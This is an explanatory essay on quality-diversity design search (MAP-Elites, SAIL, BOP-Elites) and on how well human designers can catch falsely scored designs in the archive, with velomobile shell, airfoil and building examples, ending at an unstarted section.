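# Leaving the final choice among archive elites to human designers

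## What does the designer receive, and why is the last choice left to a person?

A quality-diversity algorithm (also called an illumination algorithm) searches for many different designs and keeps the best of each kind. It returns an *archive*, or map, of often several hundred designs laid out by properties such as size or weight, whereas most optimization software returns only the design with the best score. Engineers have tried such algorithms on airfoils, car mirrors, soft robots and bicycle shells. When the search ends, a person makes the *final choice* by looking through the archive and taking one or a few designs forward. One hope is that the person will notice designs that score well for the wrong reasons, but there is little direct evidence on whether people do.

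A velomobile is a recumbent bicycle with a streamlined shell that encloses the rider. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, searched by computer for low-drag velomobile shells that differ in volume and curvature. They divided each property into 25 ranges, giving a grid of 625 compartments, and looked for the shell with the least drag in each compartment. Sixteen numbers define a shell. A fluid-dynamics program computes the drag force on it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), but a surrogate model, a statistical predictor that needs little computation, replaced most of these simulations. The drag of the resulting shells ranged from 0.8 to 5.8 newtons.

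Volume and curvature are the *features*, the properties in which designs are meant to vary. Each compartment of the grid is a *cell* and covers a small range of both. *Fitness* is the computed score used to compare designs within a cell. Here it depends only on drag, and lower drag scores higher. The best-scoring shell found so far for a cell is its *elite*. An *exploit* is a design with high fitness that lacks what the designer wanted, because the score, the simulator or the model is wrong or incomplete. A shell with low drag would be an exploit if the low drag came from an error in the simulated airflow, or if the shell had no room for the rider's knees.

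A good velomobile needs more than low drag. Gaier and colleagues explain that curvature helps against side winds and makes room for feet and knees. It also stiffens the shell, which is so thin that a flat stretch can buckle at speed. The fitness function includes none of these effects, but curvature is an axis of the map so that a designer can look at them and judge.

### How MAP-Elites fills the map

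*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description of MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity algorithm. Each design is defined by a list of numbers, x. The user supplies a function f(x) that gives the design's fitness and a function b(x) that gives its features, and decides how finely to divide each feature's range.

The algorithm has to generate designs first and then use b(x) to find which cell each belongs to. It can't start from a cell and work back to a good design, because a great many lists of numbers produce a shell of the same volume and curvature, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

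A toy grid of six cells is enough to follow the procedure. Volume is small, medium or large, and curvature is low or high. The drag figures below are invented.

1. The program generates four shells at random. Shell A is small with low curvature and has a drag of 2.0 N. Shells B and C both land in the cell for medium volume and low curvature, at 3.1 N and 2.8 N, so C stays and the program discards B. Shell D is large with high curvature, at 5.0 N.
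2. The program picks an occupied cell at random, say C's, copies the shell in it and changes some of its numbers at random. The copy, E, has medium volume and high curvature, at 3.0 N. Its cell is empty, so E moves in, although its drag is higher than C's.
3. The next random pick is E. Its altered copy, F, is large with high curvature, at 4.4 N. That beats D, and F takes the cell.
4. An altered copy of A turns out small with low curvature again, at 2.3 N. It loses to A, and the program discards it.
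5. An altered copy of F, called H, is large with low curvature, at 4.1 N. It moves into an empty cell.

| | Small volume | Medium volume | Large volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low curvature | A, 2.0 N | C, 2.8 N | H, 4.1 N |
| High curvature | empty | E, 3.0 N | F, 4.4 N |

A real run repeats the copying and comparing until time or the computing budget runs out, or until enough cells are full. That can take a while. Gaier and colleagues cite a map of walking gaits for a six-legged robot that needed twenty million evaluations.

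F never had to compete with A, because a large, highly curved shell only has to beat other shells of similar size and curvature. The map therefore keeps designs that an ordinary optimizer would discard early. F also descends from C through E, an unremarkable shell kept only because its cell was free. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in a test on small neural networks and found that the lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the map. These detours seem to help. In the same test, MAP-Elites found better top performers than an evolutionary algorithm that searched for top performance alone, though they describe their data as preliminary.

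Keeping only one elite per cell can discard the better design. Suppose the simulator gives F a drag of 4.4 N by mistake and its true drag is 6 N. F has already replaced D, whose figure of 5.0 N was correct, and the finished archive has no record of D. A designer who notices the error and rejects F has no other design to choose in that cell.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty either because no such design exists or because the search failed to produce one, and the map does not show which. Gaier and colleagues met a version of this problem when they described their shells in two ways, with purpose-built curves and by deforming a base shape. The deformation method could hardly produce shells with both very high volume and very high curvature. Judged by its map alone, curvature seemed bad for large shells. The map from the purpose-built curves showed no clear disadvantage, so the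 apparent aerodynamic rule came from the way the shells were described.

### What a single optimum or a Pareto front would leave out

An ordinary optimizer run on the toy problem would return A. If the rider doesn't fit into a small shell, A is useless, and it doesn't show how much drag a larger shell would add.

The usual remedy is multi-objective optimization. The user names several objectives, and the program returns a *Pareto front*, which is the set of designs that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose the objectives in the toy problem are low drag and large volume, and shells of the same size class count as equal in volume. The front is then A, C and H. E and F drop out because C and H offer the same volume with less drag. But E and F are the highly curved shells and quite possibly the stiffest, and stiffness was not an objective. The user could add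 it as a third objective, but someone would first have to write a model that computes it. The front can also shrink to very few designs, since, as Gaier and colleagues point out, multi-objective search yields a few variations on one dominant theme when objectives do not conflict. In the toy problem, only A remains if the objectives are low drag and *small* volume.

Hagg, Gaier and colleagues (2025), in *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics*, rate quality-diversity search highest for the diversity of its results, though these include weaker designs. In their comparison, multimodal optimization, which spreads its solutions over the numbers that define each design (the x of MAP-Elites), produces a less varied set that scores better. They think a Pareto front is less suited to early design work, where the aim is to learn how different designs solve a problem.

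The mathematical boundary between quality-diversity and multi-objective optimization isn't sharp. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) turns each of many target points in feature space into an objective that combines a design's quality with its distance from that point. The goal is then a set of designs in which at least one does well on each objective. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes hybrids, archives that keep a whole Pareto front in every cell. For the designer, the plain archive differs because it deliberately includes designs with worse scores, and someone must have a reason to prefer one of them.

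### The case for human choice

One reason to leave the last choice to a person is that designers already work this way. For *Parameters Tell the Design Story*, Bradner, Iorio and Davis (2014), who worked at the software company Autodesk, interviewed 18 professionals, 15 from architecture and 3 from manufacturing, about their use of optimization software. They were surprised to find that many interviewees treated the top-scoring design as a starting point. In one firm, the aesthetic designers used the structurally optimal form of a high-rise as their initial sketch. Interviewees used the software most in the earliest, conceptual phase, and they repeatedly returned to Pareto plots to pick out designs that looked interesting. Some of their criteria had no formula. A structural engineer, for example, remarked that designers see slight variations in form as "either elegant or fat".

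Eighteen interviews, most of them with architects, cannot establish how common these practices are. The interviews also predate the main MAP-Elites paper, so the interviewees were describing how they chose from Pareto plots and other large sets of solutions. Bradner and colleagues did not assess the quality of the resulting designs. One interviewee found even the pictures of the results "hard to digest", and another thought that a person who turns out 1,200 variations is no longer an architect. The researchers worried that so many layers of abstraction might lead designers to make important decisions on incomplete information.

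Another argument for leaving the choice to a person is that designers may form their preferences only after seeing what is feasible. Rick Balling, an engineer at Brigham Young University, coined the phrase "design by shopping" in the late 1990s for a procedure in which people look at the feasible designs, form a preference, and then choose. In *Trade Space Exploration Using Visual Steering and Multi-Dimensional Data Visualization*, a 2010 lecture at MIT, Simpson shows a table of dozens of vehicle concepts with eighteen numbers apiece and asks which is best. He argues that no one can capture a decision-maker's preferences in advance, because designers want to learn what is feasible and what trade-offs they face before they commit. Miller, Simpson and colleagues (2013) make a stronger claim in *Preference construction, sequential decision making, and trade space exploration*, that designers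 construct their preferences while they are satisfying them. If that is right, no one could have written the missing preferences into the fitness function.

Shopping is vulnerable to exploits, however, because a designer who learns from the archive what is attainable also learns from its false entries. One shell with an impossibly low drag figure can make the correct figures around it look poor.

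Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018), in *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*, applied design by shopping to quality-diversity archives. They group similar designs, show the engineer one from each group, and start a new search from the group the engineer picks. They state, as a premise rather than a finding, that design decisions rest on the engineer's intuition and cannot be automated. In their airfoil experiment, the researchers took the five largest groups and followed each one by a fixed rule, so no engineer made a choice.

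A pick that starts a new search is somewhat like *preference feedback*, which is people's comparisons of model outputs, used to train language models. Both affect what is produced next. A final choice is made after the search ends, so it determines only which design goes forward.

Energy system planners have reached a similar position. Their method, modelling to generate alternatives, finds the cheapest plan and then looks for very different plans that cost only a little more. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that the cost differences among these plans may be much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem definition, and that a decision-maker may prefer one for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political favour. *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (2024) adds that the method lets stakeholders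 set their own priorities, so researchers no longer have to guess them.

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) states that a varied set of near-optimal plans makes it more likely, but not certain, that some plan serves an aim the model left out. Similarly, an archive of bicycle shells that varies volume and curvature may contain none that are easy to climb into, and then the designer cannot choose one, however good their judgment.

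### Two claims inside the "overfitting" argument

Gaier and colleagues also warn that pure optimization may produce designs that "overfit" the objectives, a problem related to exploits. Such designs match the scoring criteria better than they meet the needs of the job. A designer with expert knowledge could recognize that a lower-scoring design is better for the application.

Volume is the clearest example in Gaier and colleagues' paper. Less volume means less drag, so a search for low drag alone favors ever smaller shells, and a shell with no volume is useless. A designer could measure the rider and the machinery and add their dimensions to the search as constraints. Gaier and colleagues instead offer good shells at many volumes, and the designer browses them and picks one that fits or would fit with small adjustments.

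This argument is partly persuasive, but it merges the claim that a person can supply wishes nobody formalized, such as room for the rider or a pleasing shape, with the claim that a person can spot designs that score better than they should. These tasks require different knowledge. Designers can supply a wish if they know what they want or find out by looking. Spotting a false score requires them to know something about the design that the simulator got wrong, or at least have grounds to distrust a number.

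The rider example supports the claim about wishes very well but the claim about exploits much less, even though a shell too small for its rider does count as an exploit. The tiny shell's drag figure is correct, and everyone knows that a rider needs room. Volume is also an axis of the map, so a designer can see the fault from the shell's position. Shell F from the toy grid, by contrast, has a true drag of 6 N but a computed drag of 4.4 N, which makes it look like the best large, highly curved shell anyone has found. A designer can't see this error from F's position, because its cell has a sensible volume.

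The interviews and the literature on design by shopping give the claim about wishes some support. The claim about exploits still needs a test, because neither Bradner's interviews nor the shell experiments checked whether designers would reject a falsely scored design. The consequences also differ if the claims are wrong, since a designer who never finds the right words for a wish ends up with a shell they like less, while one who believes F's drag figure builds a slow vehicle and expects it to be fast.

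## How is the map of designs made, and how much of it has been checked?

MAP-Elites runs the simulator on every design it tries, which takes too long for bicycle shells. Gaier and colleagues estimate that 100,000 simulations, a modest number for this kind of search, would take more than four months of computing. Their own method, *surrogate-assisted illumination* (SAIL), needed only 1,000 simulations and a little over a day, because a surrogate model scores nearly all the candidates. Most drag figures in the finished map are therefore predictions, and some will be wrong even if the simulator is perfectly accurate.

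### How SAIL builds a map

SAIL alternates between simulating a few designs and searching a model of the results.

1. The program simulates an initial set of designs. It spreads them evenly over the possible parameter values with a Sobol sequence, a standard recipe for placing points without clumps or gaps. Each run of the real simulator is a *precise evaluation*, and the computing budget is a number of these.
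2. It fits a Gaussian process, a kind of statistical model, to the results. For any new design x, the model returns a predicted fitness μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It runs MAP-Elites on the model in place of the simulator and scores each candidate by its *upper confidence bound*, UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x). The user sets the number κ (kappa), which determines how much uncertainty counts in a design's favor. The result is an *acquisition map*, which holds the design most worth simulating in each cell.
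4. It picks a few cells spread evenly over the acquisition map, simulates the designs in them, adds the results to the data and returns to step 2.
5. When the budget is gone, the program runs MAP-Elites on the model one last time, with μ(x) alone as the score. This produces the *prediction map*, which goes to the designer.

A Gaussian process predicts a design's fitness from its similarity to designs already simulated. In the simplest version, the similarity of two designs is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their lists of numbers. Identical designs have k = 1, and k falls towards 0 as d increases. Suppose the program has simulated a single shell and found its fitness to be 3 points above average. For any other shell, the model then predicts a fitness 3k points above average, with σ = √(1 − k²). The table compares a shell similar to the simulated one with a very different one.

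| Distance from the simulated shell | μ | σ | UCB with κ = 1 | UCB with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.47 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 5.36 |

With κ = 1 the program would simulate the close relative next, and with κ = 5 the distant one. Raising κ shifts the search from refining what is already known to exploring new areas.

The formula for σ doesn't include the simulated score of 3. With more data, scores affect σ indirectly, because the program uses them to tune how quickly similarity fades with distance. A small σ means that the program has simulated a similar design, but it doesn't measure whether the simulator was right.

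Favoring uncertain designs makes sense while simulations remain, because simulating a shell that the model overrates lowers its predicted fitness and improves the model. The program runs no simulations after it makes the prediction map, so overestimates there go uncorrected. Leaving out σ removes the bonus for uncertain designs but doesn't penalize them, so a shell with a predicted fitness of 2.65 and a σ of 0.47 will displace a simulated one at 2.60. Because the final search looks for the highest prediction in each cell, it will tend to find designs that the model overrates.

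Gaier and colleagues preferred the upper confidence bound partly because other common scores compare a candidate with the best design so far, and in many cells the program has not simulated any design to compare it with.

### The airfoil test

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, first tried SAIL on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The program had to minimize drag while matching the area of RAE2822, a high-performing airfoil, and producing at least as much lift. Ten numbers define each airfoil. The map's two features were the height of the airfoil's highest point and the position of that point along the airfoil. Dividing each feature into 25 ranges gives 625 cells, of which 577 are geometrically possible. The budget was 1,000 precise evaluations, 50 for the initial set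 and then 10 per round.

Simulating an airfoil takes a fraction of a second, so the researchers could simulate every elite in the finished map, which a user of SAIL normally could not do. More than 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the simulated value. SAIL had used only 1,000 simulations to make the map. A conventional optimizer needed the same number to find a near-optimal airfoil in a single cell, and plain MAP-Elites did worse than SAIL with 100,000.

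Still, up to 10% of the 577 elites, or about 58, have larger errors, and nothing marks which ones. Someone who picks five elites at random has up to a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). Some of these airfoils will be better than predicted, which does no harm, but the paper doesn't report how many. Designers are also drawn to airfoils with good scores, so the overrated ones probably end up on more shortlists than they would by chance.

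The 5% also applies to the logarithm of the drag coefficient, so it allows a larger error in the drag itself. At a fitness of 5, an error of 5% is 0.25. The later paper on bicycle shells equates a fitness of 5 with a drag coefficient of 10⁻⁵, which implies logarithms to base 10 and makes 0.25 a factor of 1.8 in the drag. A coefficient that low would be extraordinary for an airfoil, so the researchers may have used natural logarithms, which would make the factor 1.3. Either way, an elite that counts as accurate can have a drag figure that is off by more than a fifth.

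Lift was harder to predict. Gaier and colleagues report that more than 80% of the lift predictions were within 5%, so up to 115 elites had larger errors. An airfoil that produces less lift than RAE2822 fails the task no matter how low its drag is.

The large drag errors clustered in a region of the map where the simulator often failed to converge, meaning that its calculation never settled on an answer. SAIL discarded such designs and simulated the next candidate instead, so the model probably had little data to learn from in that region. A log of the failed runs would show a reviewer where to doubt the predictions, but the prediction map doesn't include those failures.

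Gaier and colleagues conclude that, because the models are accurate, one can trust the map's picture of the feature space even without simulating the designs in it. This seems right for general patterns. In their map, taller airfoils perform worse than flatter ones, and 58 bad entries out of 577 wouldn't change that. But the models' accuracy is a weaker reason to trust the particular airfoil someone wants to build.

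The obvious precaution is to simulate the shortlist. For bicycle shells, the estimate of four months for 100,000 simulations means roughly two minutes each, so checking ten finalists would take about twenty minutes and checking a full map of 625 would take most of a day. Designers can also add the new results to the model and redraw the map with little computing. But these checks only find shells whose performance the model overestimated. If the model underestimated a good shell, another shell probably took its cell in the map, so the designer never saw it.

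### What the bicycle shells add

For the shells, Gaier and colleagues used the same 25 × 25 grid and budget of 1,000 simulations, 200 of them for the initial set. They again tested the predictions by simulating the designs in the finished maps. They say only that the majority of predictions were within 5%, this time of the drag force itself. Aerodynamics is harder to model in three dimensions, and a shell is defined by sixteen numbers, compared with ten for an airfoil.

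They ran the whole experiment with both *encodings* (ways of turning sixteen numbers into a shape). One encoding uses purpose-built curves, and the other deforms a base shape. The deformation encoding wrongly made curvature look bad for large shells.

The misleading pattern appeared in a map of *simulated* drag, and it took the map from the other encoding to expose it. Checking every elite in the simulator would not have done so, because the drag figures for the large, highly curved shells were already as accurate as the simulator could make them.

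Model accuracy would also have been a poor guide to which map to trust. The map of deformed shells had the false pattern, but its predictions were more accurate. Most were within 0.05 newtons of the simulated drag, compared with 0.10 newtons for the shells made from curves.

A map can therefore mislead designers about the design space as well as about a single design, and errors about the space may well do more damage. If a designer takes one overrated shell forward, they find out when someone simulates it again or builds it. But nothing later in the process corrects a designer who wrongly concludes that curvature is bad for large vehicles and stops looking at curved ones.

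It is hard to say how often this happens from two encodings of one vehicle. In more than two-thirds of the cells, the two encodings produced shells whose drag differed by no more than 5%. The larger differences were at the edges of the feature ranges, so the results for extreme combinations are the most doubtful. In one corner the pattern reversed, and the deformation encoding found better large, low-curvature shells than the purpose-built curves did.

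Gaier and colleagues also drew a much finer map, with 250 × 250 cells, from a model trained on the coarse grid. They used it to see how each of the sixteen numbers varies across good designs, which helps in adjusting an encoding. It would be far less reliable for choosing a shell. It has 62,500 cells, a hundred times as many as the coarse map, but rests on the same 1,000 simulations, so at most 1.6% of the cells can contain a simulated shell.

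### When the axes are predictions too

SAIL predicts only the fitness. It can calculate the volume of a shell exactly from its geometry. Other features, such as the turbulence behind a building, come from the simulation, so a search that can't simulate every candidate has to predict them too.

Hagg, Wilde and colleagues (2021) extended SAIL in this way in *Designing Air Flow with Surrogate-assisted Phenotypic Niching*. *Phenotypic niching* means grouping designs by their form or behavior instead of by the numbers that define them. They placed two-dimensional shapes in a simulated wind and looked for shapes that keep the highest wind speed low. The features were the shape's area and the turbulence it causes. One run took 23 hours and 1,024 simulations, and it produced 494 different air flows. They estimated that SAIL would have needed over five years for the same result, because it would have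 had to simulate every candidate to find its cell.

They compared the predicted order of the shapes with the simulated order, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Area, which is simple geometry, scored 1.00. The two flow quantities, turbulence and top wind speed, scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

A wrong feature prediction puts a design in the wrong cell. Hagg and colleagues saw this in a test problem that needed less computation, where they could calculate the true features of every shape. When they redrew the map with the true values, some cells were left empty because their shapes belonged elsewhere. They filled most of these gaps by building the map on a 32 × 32 grid and merging it down to 16 × 16. The search also ignores how uncertain the feature predictions are. They argue that accounting for this would needlessly complicate the modelling, although they list it as the most urgent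 topic for future work.

In the velomobile example, a human reviewer can easily reject a shell too small for its rider because volume is an axis of the map and the program measures it exactly. If the axis shows predicted turbulence, a wrong prediction can put a building in the low-turbulence column when it doesn't belong there, and that position will make the reviewer more confident in the design.

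### Buildings and city blocks

In *Efficient Quality Diversity Optimization of 3D Buildings through 2D Pre-Optimization*, Hagg, Kliemank and colleagues (2023) looked for building shapes that cause little wind nuisance, which building codes judge by the highest wind speed near the building. Three-dimensional wind simulation takes so much computation that even 1,000 runs may be impractical, so they did most of the work in two dimensions.

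The researchers first used the phenotypic niching method to produce an archive of 1,024 floor plans, running about 1,000 two-dimensional simulations, which take little compute. They selected 16 representative plans, extended each upwards to a fixed height and simulated the air flow around it in three dimensions. They then trained another Gaussian process on those 16 buildings to predict three-dimensional flow figures from two-dimensional ones, and used it to estimate the figures for the other 1,008. Of the 1,024 buildings in the final map, 1.6% had been simulated in three dimensions.

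The two-dimensional simulations predicted the three-dimensional results better than one might expect, given that turbulence behaves differently in two and three dimensions. A linear model explained at least 90% of the variation in the three-dimensional results for floor plans that the search had optimized, and about 60% for plans spread evenly over the design space. The researchers also tested the Gaussian process by holding back some of the simulated buildings and predicting their results from the rest. Again, the optimized plans were much easier to rank.

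These tests mostly show that the model ranks buildings correctly. That is enough for the search, which only compares designs with each other. But a building code sets an absolute limit, and a model can rank every building correctly while still placing too many of them below that limit.

Hagg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully validate the three-dimensional designs. The simulation leaves out the ground and the roof, and all buildings have the same height and vertical walls, so even the 16 simulated buildings only approximate real ones. They present the map as a starting point and advise engineers to run high-resolution simulations of their preferred designs.

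*ARCH-Elites* (Galanos, Liapis and colleagues, 2021) goes further in replacing simulation. It rearranges city blocks around Harvard and MIT. Fitness is the floor space index, the total floor area divided by the plot area, which the program calculates exactly. The two features are the share of open space calm enough to sit in during a storm and the area where the storm's wind is dangerous to pedestrians. A wind model that the researchers trained beforehand predicts both.

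Each run made 4,000 predictions in a few hours, while a conventional wind comfort study of one layout takes about a week. The runs filled 46% of the 20 × 20 grid for Harvard and 29% for MIT, or about 184 and 116 layouts. Galanos and colleagues report no full simulation of any of these layouts, and their two-page paper gives no accuracy figure for the wind model. Unlike SAIL, this search did not run new simulations to keep correcting the model as it moved into unfamiliar designs.

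The arrangement also favors dense layouts whose wind the model underestimates. Each cell keeps its densest layout, and the wind model's predictions determine which cell a layout enters. If the model underestimates the wind in a very dense layout, that layout enters a calm cell and replaces less dense ones that really are calm. A designer who asks for the densest layout with safe streets would then get the one with the largest error in its favor. The paper gives no evidence of how often this happened. At a week each, simulating all 184 Harvard layouts would take about three and a half years, but simulating two finalists would take two weeks, a small fraction of the time it takes to plan a neighborhood.

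### Archives that contain only simulated designs

The alternative is to show designers only what the program has simulated. Plain MAP-Elites already does this, but it needs more simulations than most engineering problems allow. Kent, Gaier and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer, BOP-Elites, in *Bayesian Optimisation for Quality Diversity Search with Coupled Descriptor Functions*. Two of its developers, Gaier and Mouret, also developed SAIL.

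BOP-Elites uses Gaussian processes to decide what to simulate but fills its archive only with the simulated results. For each candidate x and each cell r, it calculates the expected improvement EI_r(x), the amount by which x should beat the cell's current elite on average, counting a disappointing result as zero. It multiplies this by the probability that x belongs in that cell and adds up the products over all cells:

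EJIE(x) = Σ P(x belongs in r) × EI_r(x)

The program simulates the candidate with the highest sum and then starts again. The formula treats an empty cell as if it held an elite with a fitness of zero, so designs that might fill an empty cell get high scores. Unlike the phenotypic niching method, the formula accounts for uncertainty in the feature predictions.

Kent and colleagues compared the methods on the airfoil problem with 1,250 simulations for 625 cells. The figures below are sums of fitness over the whole map, averaged over 100 runs. For the prediction maps, they simulated the recommended designs and scored a design as zero if it belonged in a different cell.

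| Method | Best simulated designs | Prediction map |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL (features measured exactly) | 1,833 | 1,875 |
| BOP-Elites (features measured exactly) | 2,207 | 2,199 |
| Phenotypic niching (features predicted) | 1,485 | 1,863 |
| BOP-Elites (features predicted) | 2,206 | 2,091 |

Discarding SAIL's predictions and keeping the best simulated airfoil in each cell would have lowered the total score by about 2%. With BOP-Elites, the simulated archive was slightly better than the prediction map, and 5% better when the program had to predict the features. Only phenotypic niching benefited much from its predictions. Overall, there was little reason to show a designer unchecked airfoils on this problem.

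The number of simulations limits how many checked designs a map can hold. Kent and colleagues suggest about two simulations per cell. At that rate, the 16 building simulations would support a map of eight buildings. When they gave BOP-Elites a 50 × 50 grid and the same 1,250 simulations, it could fill at most half of the 2,500 cells, and it concentrated on the high-scoring parts. On three test functions, its archive of simulated designs reached only about half the total score of a prediction map drawn from a model trained on the coarser grid. Someone with a fixed number of simulations must therefore choose between a coarse map of checked designs and a fine map of mostly unchecked ones. The coarse map looks better for picking a design to build.

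Failed simulations also caused a problem in the airfoil experiments. At first the researchers followed SAIL and skipped designs on which the simulator did not converge. But a failed run returns no score, so the model's high prediction for that design stayed unchanged and the program kept selecting it. The researchers had to add a separate classifier that estimates whether a simulation will succeed. With it, BOP-Elites attempted 83 invalid airfoils per run on average, compared with 373 for SAIL. Uncorrected predictions may also help to explain why the drag errors in the original airfoil map clustered where the simulator tended to fail.

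*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search*, an earlier preprint by Kent, Gaier and colleagues from July 2023, calls an archive of simulated designs a "risk free solution set", assuming that the simulator always gives the same answer for the same design. That description is too strong for anyone who plans to build the design, because simulation removes the surrogate model's errors but not the simulator's own. Exploits of the simulator's errors are among those that can still reach the designer.

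This assumption fails in many problems. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) deals with noisy problems, where the same design can get a different fitness, and even land in a different cell, each time the program evaluates it. A design can then take a cell because of one lucky evaluation. Programs usually guard against this by evaluating every design a fixed number of times before it may enter the archive, which multiplies the computation needed.

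### Showing the uncertainty of each cell

A map that contains predictions could also show how uncertain each one is. SAIL's model can calculate this uncertainty, σ, for every elite without further simulation, but the colors of the published airfoil map show only fitness. The study doesn't compare σ with the prediction errors, so it is unknown whether σ would have identified the 58 poorly predicted airfoils.

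Some recent work in other fields does display uncertainty. Neumann, Dumuid and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization*, searched for healthy ways for children to divide a 24-hour day. Their predictions come from a regression on data from more than 1,000 Australian children. For each health outcome, they draw two maps side by side, one showing the expected benefit in each cell and one showing the uncertainty in that estimate.

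The pairs of maps differ a good deal between outcomes. For aerobic fitness, the days with the best predicted values also had low uncertainty. For life satisfaction and body mass index, the best predicted values were among the more uncertain ones, which suggests that the search had moved into areas where the model had little data to support its predictions. A designer who saw only the map of predictions couldn't see this difference.

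Neumann and colleagues also included uncertainty in the search's fitness function, F(x) = E(x) − C × U(x), where E is the expected benefit, U is its uncertainty and C is a penalty weight, which they set at 6.36. This is SAIL's acquisition score with the sign of the uncertainty term reversed, so uncertainty lowers a design's score. In a version with seven activities, the day with the highest predicted school results originally scored 580, with an uncertainty of 73. With the penalty, the best day scored 572, with an uncertainty of 65. The original day contained 609 minutes of school activities and 137 minutes of sitting in vehicles, while the new one contained 418 minutes of school and 190 of travel. The new day is better supported by the data, but few parents would choose it.

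The uncertainty in this model cannot fall below the ordinary variation between children, which is the same for every cell. For life satisfaction, that minimum is 4,634, and the day with the best prediction has an uncertainty of 4,648, which is 0.3% higher. The colors on the uncertainty map can make such a small difference look important. The researchers did not test whether health professionals who see both maps choose differently from those who see one.

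*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) includes a variant of its method that lets the user choose between predicted quality and certainty. Each cell keeps a Pareto front of up to ten sequences, from those with the best predictions to those with the most certain ones, so a reviewer can pick a safe or a bold design for the same combination of features. This may make the archive ten times as large.

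All these measures describe the surrogate model's uncertainty. They would not have helped with shell F, the velomobile from the toy grid with a computed drag of 4.4 N and a true drag of 6 N, because that error came from the simulator. In a Gaussian process without a noise term, σ is zero for any design already simulated, so a map that displayed σ would show F as one of its most reliable entries.

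## What kinds of exploit can reach the designer, and what would reveal them?

Which check reveals an exploit depends on where the exploit comes from. A designer can see at a glance that a velomobile shell is too small for its rider, but not that the drag figure for shell F in the toy grid is false. Exploits have four main sources. The score may leave out a requirement, such as room for the rider. The surrogate model may overrate a design, as SAIL's did with some airfoils. The simulator may get the physics wrong. The *evaluation code*, the program that runs each test and turns the result into a score, may have a fault that gives a design credit for something it didn't do.

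| Source of the exploit | What would reveal it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out a requirement | A look at the shape or the behavior; a simulation of conditions that the score ignores | A second simulator that computes the same score |
| The surrogate model overrates the design | One run of the real simulator | A look at the shape |
| The simulator gets the physics wrong | A second simulator with different weaknesses; a physical test; sometimes a look at the behavior or a plausibility bound | Another run of the same simulator |
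| The evaluation code has a fault | Separately written test code; reading the design, if it is a program; a plausibility bound in extreme cases | Another run of the same test, unless the fault comes and goes |

A *plausibility bound* is a limit that no real design can beat, whatever its shape, because of physics or the hardware it runs on.

### Airfoils that work at one flight condition

In 1987 Mark Drela, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, used traditional methods to design an airfoil called DAE-11 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes his attempt to improve it with an optimizer. The optimizer searched for a single best airfoil, but the same problem would arise in every cell of a quality-diversity archive built with the same score.

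The optimizer minimized drag at one value of lift. With no other requirements, it produced an airfoil too thin to build. Drela then set fixed values for the thickness at two points, the angles of the front and rear edges, and the airfoil's tendency to pitch nose-down. Finding suitable constraints took several attempts. With 40 free parameters, the optimizer then cut drag by about 16% according to the chapter's drag figures, although its text gives 13%.

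Drela next computed the drag over the whole range of lift. As the optimizer gained parameters, the range in which the new airfoil beat DAE-11 narrowed almost to zero. In practice, the "optimized" airfoils were considerably worse than DAE-11.

The cause was a small bump that the optimizer had added to the wing. On a slow aircraft's wing, the smooth layer of air next to the surface tends to lift off and reattach further back, leaving a pocket of slow air underneath called a separation bubble. The mixing as the flow reattaches adds drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump itself and forms a bigger bubble than it would without the bump. At higher lift, the flow turns turbulent too far forward, friction rises quickly, and the wing soon stalls.

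The obvious remedy is to score the design under more than one condition. Drela tried two values of lift and got two bumps, with low drag at both values and a penalty away from them. Six values produced six bumps, but the penalties between those values were much smaller, and the airfoil was slightly better than DAE-11 over part of the range. Drela concluded that the number of conditions in the score has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of design parameters, so large problems require a great deal of computation.

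An expert can see several problems in the shapes of these airfoils. The bumps are visible in the drawings, and someone who knows that separation bubbles move can work out that a fixed bump suits only one condition. Drela also noticed a hollow in the upper surface and a sharply curved rear edge, both hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. But Drela, who had designed the original airfoil and helped write the flow simulator, thought that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump result. The weakness of the first airfoil showed up in its drag curve and was then traced to the bump.

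The chapter's other example is RAE2822, the airfoil that SAIL had to match in area and lift. Drela first fixed its thickness at a single point. The optimizer cut drag by 40%, but it thinned the airfoil elsewhere, where a jet's wing needs room for its main structure. With a better structural constraint, the optimizer still cut drag by 37% at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound). Most of that reduction disappeared at other speeds, and at lower speeds drag was considerably higher than before.

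When the score covered four speeds, the airfoil looked like a real improvement, and its upper surface appeared quite smooth. It still had one bump for each speed, and the bumps showed clearly in a plot of the pressure waves in the surrounding air. A designer with only the outline would probably have missed them, but this would have done little harm here because the airfoil also performed well between the four speeds.

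If the score covers only one condition, every elite may have a bump, so a gallery of shapes gives little protection. Designers usually spot a fault by comparing a design with its neighbors, and a fault that all of them share doesn't stand out. Someone who browses 500 bumpy airfoils may even conclude that good airfoils have bumps. Simulating each finalist over the full range of conditions is safer, and the same simulator can do it.

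### What researchers noticed in simulated creatures, brakes and rocks

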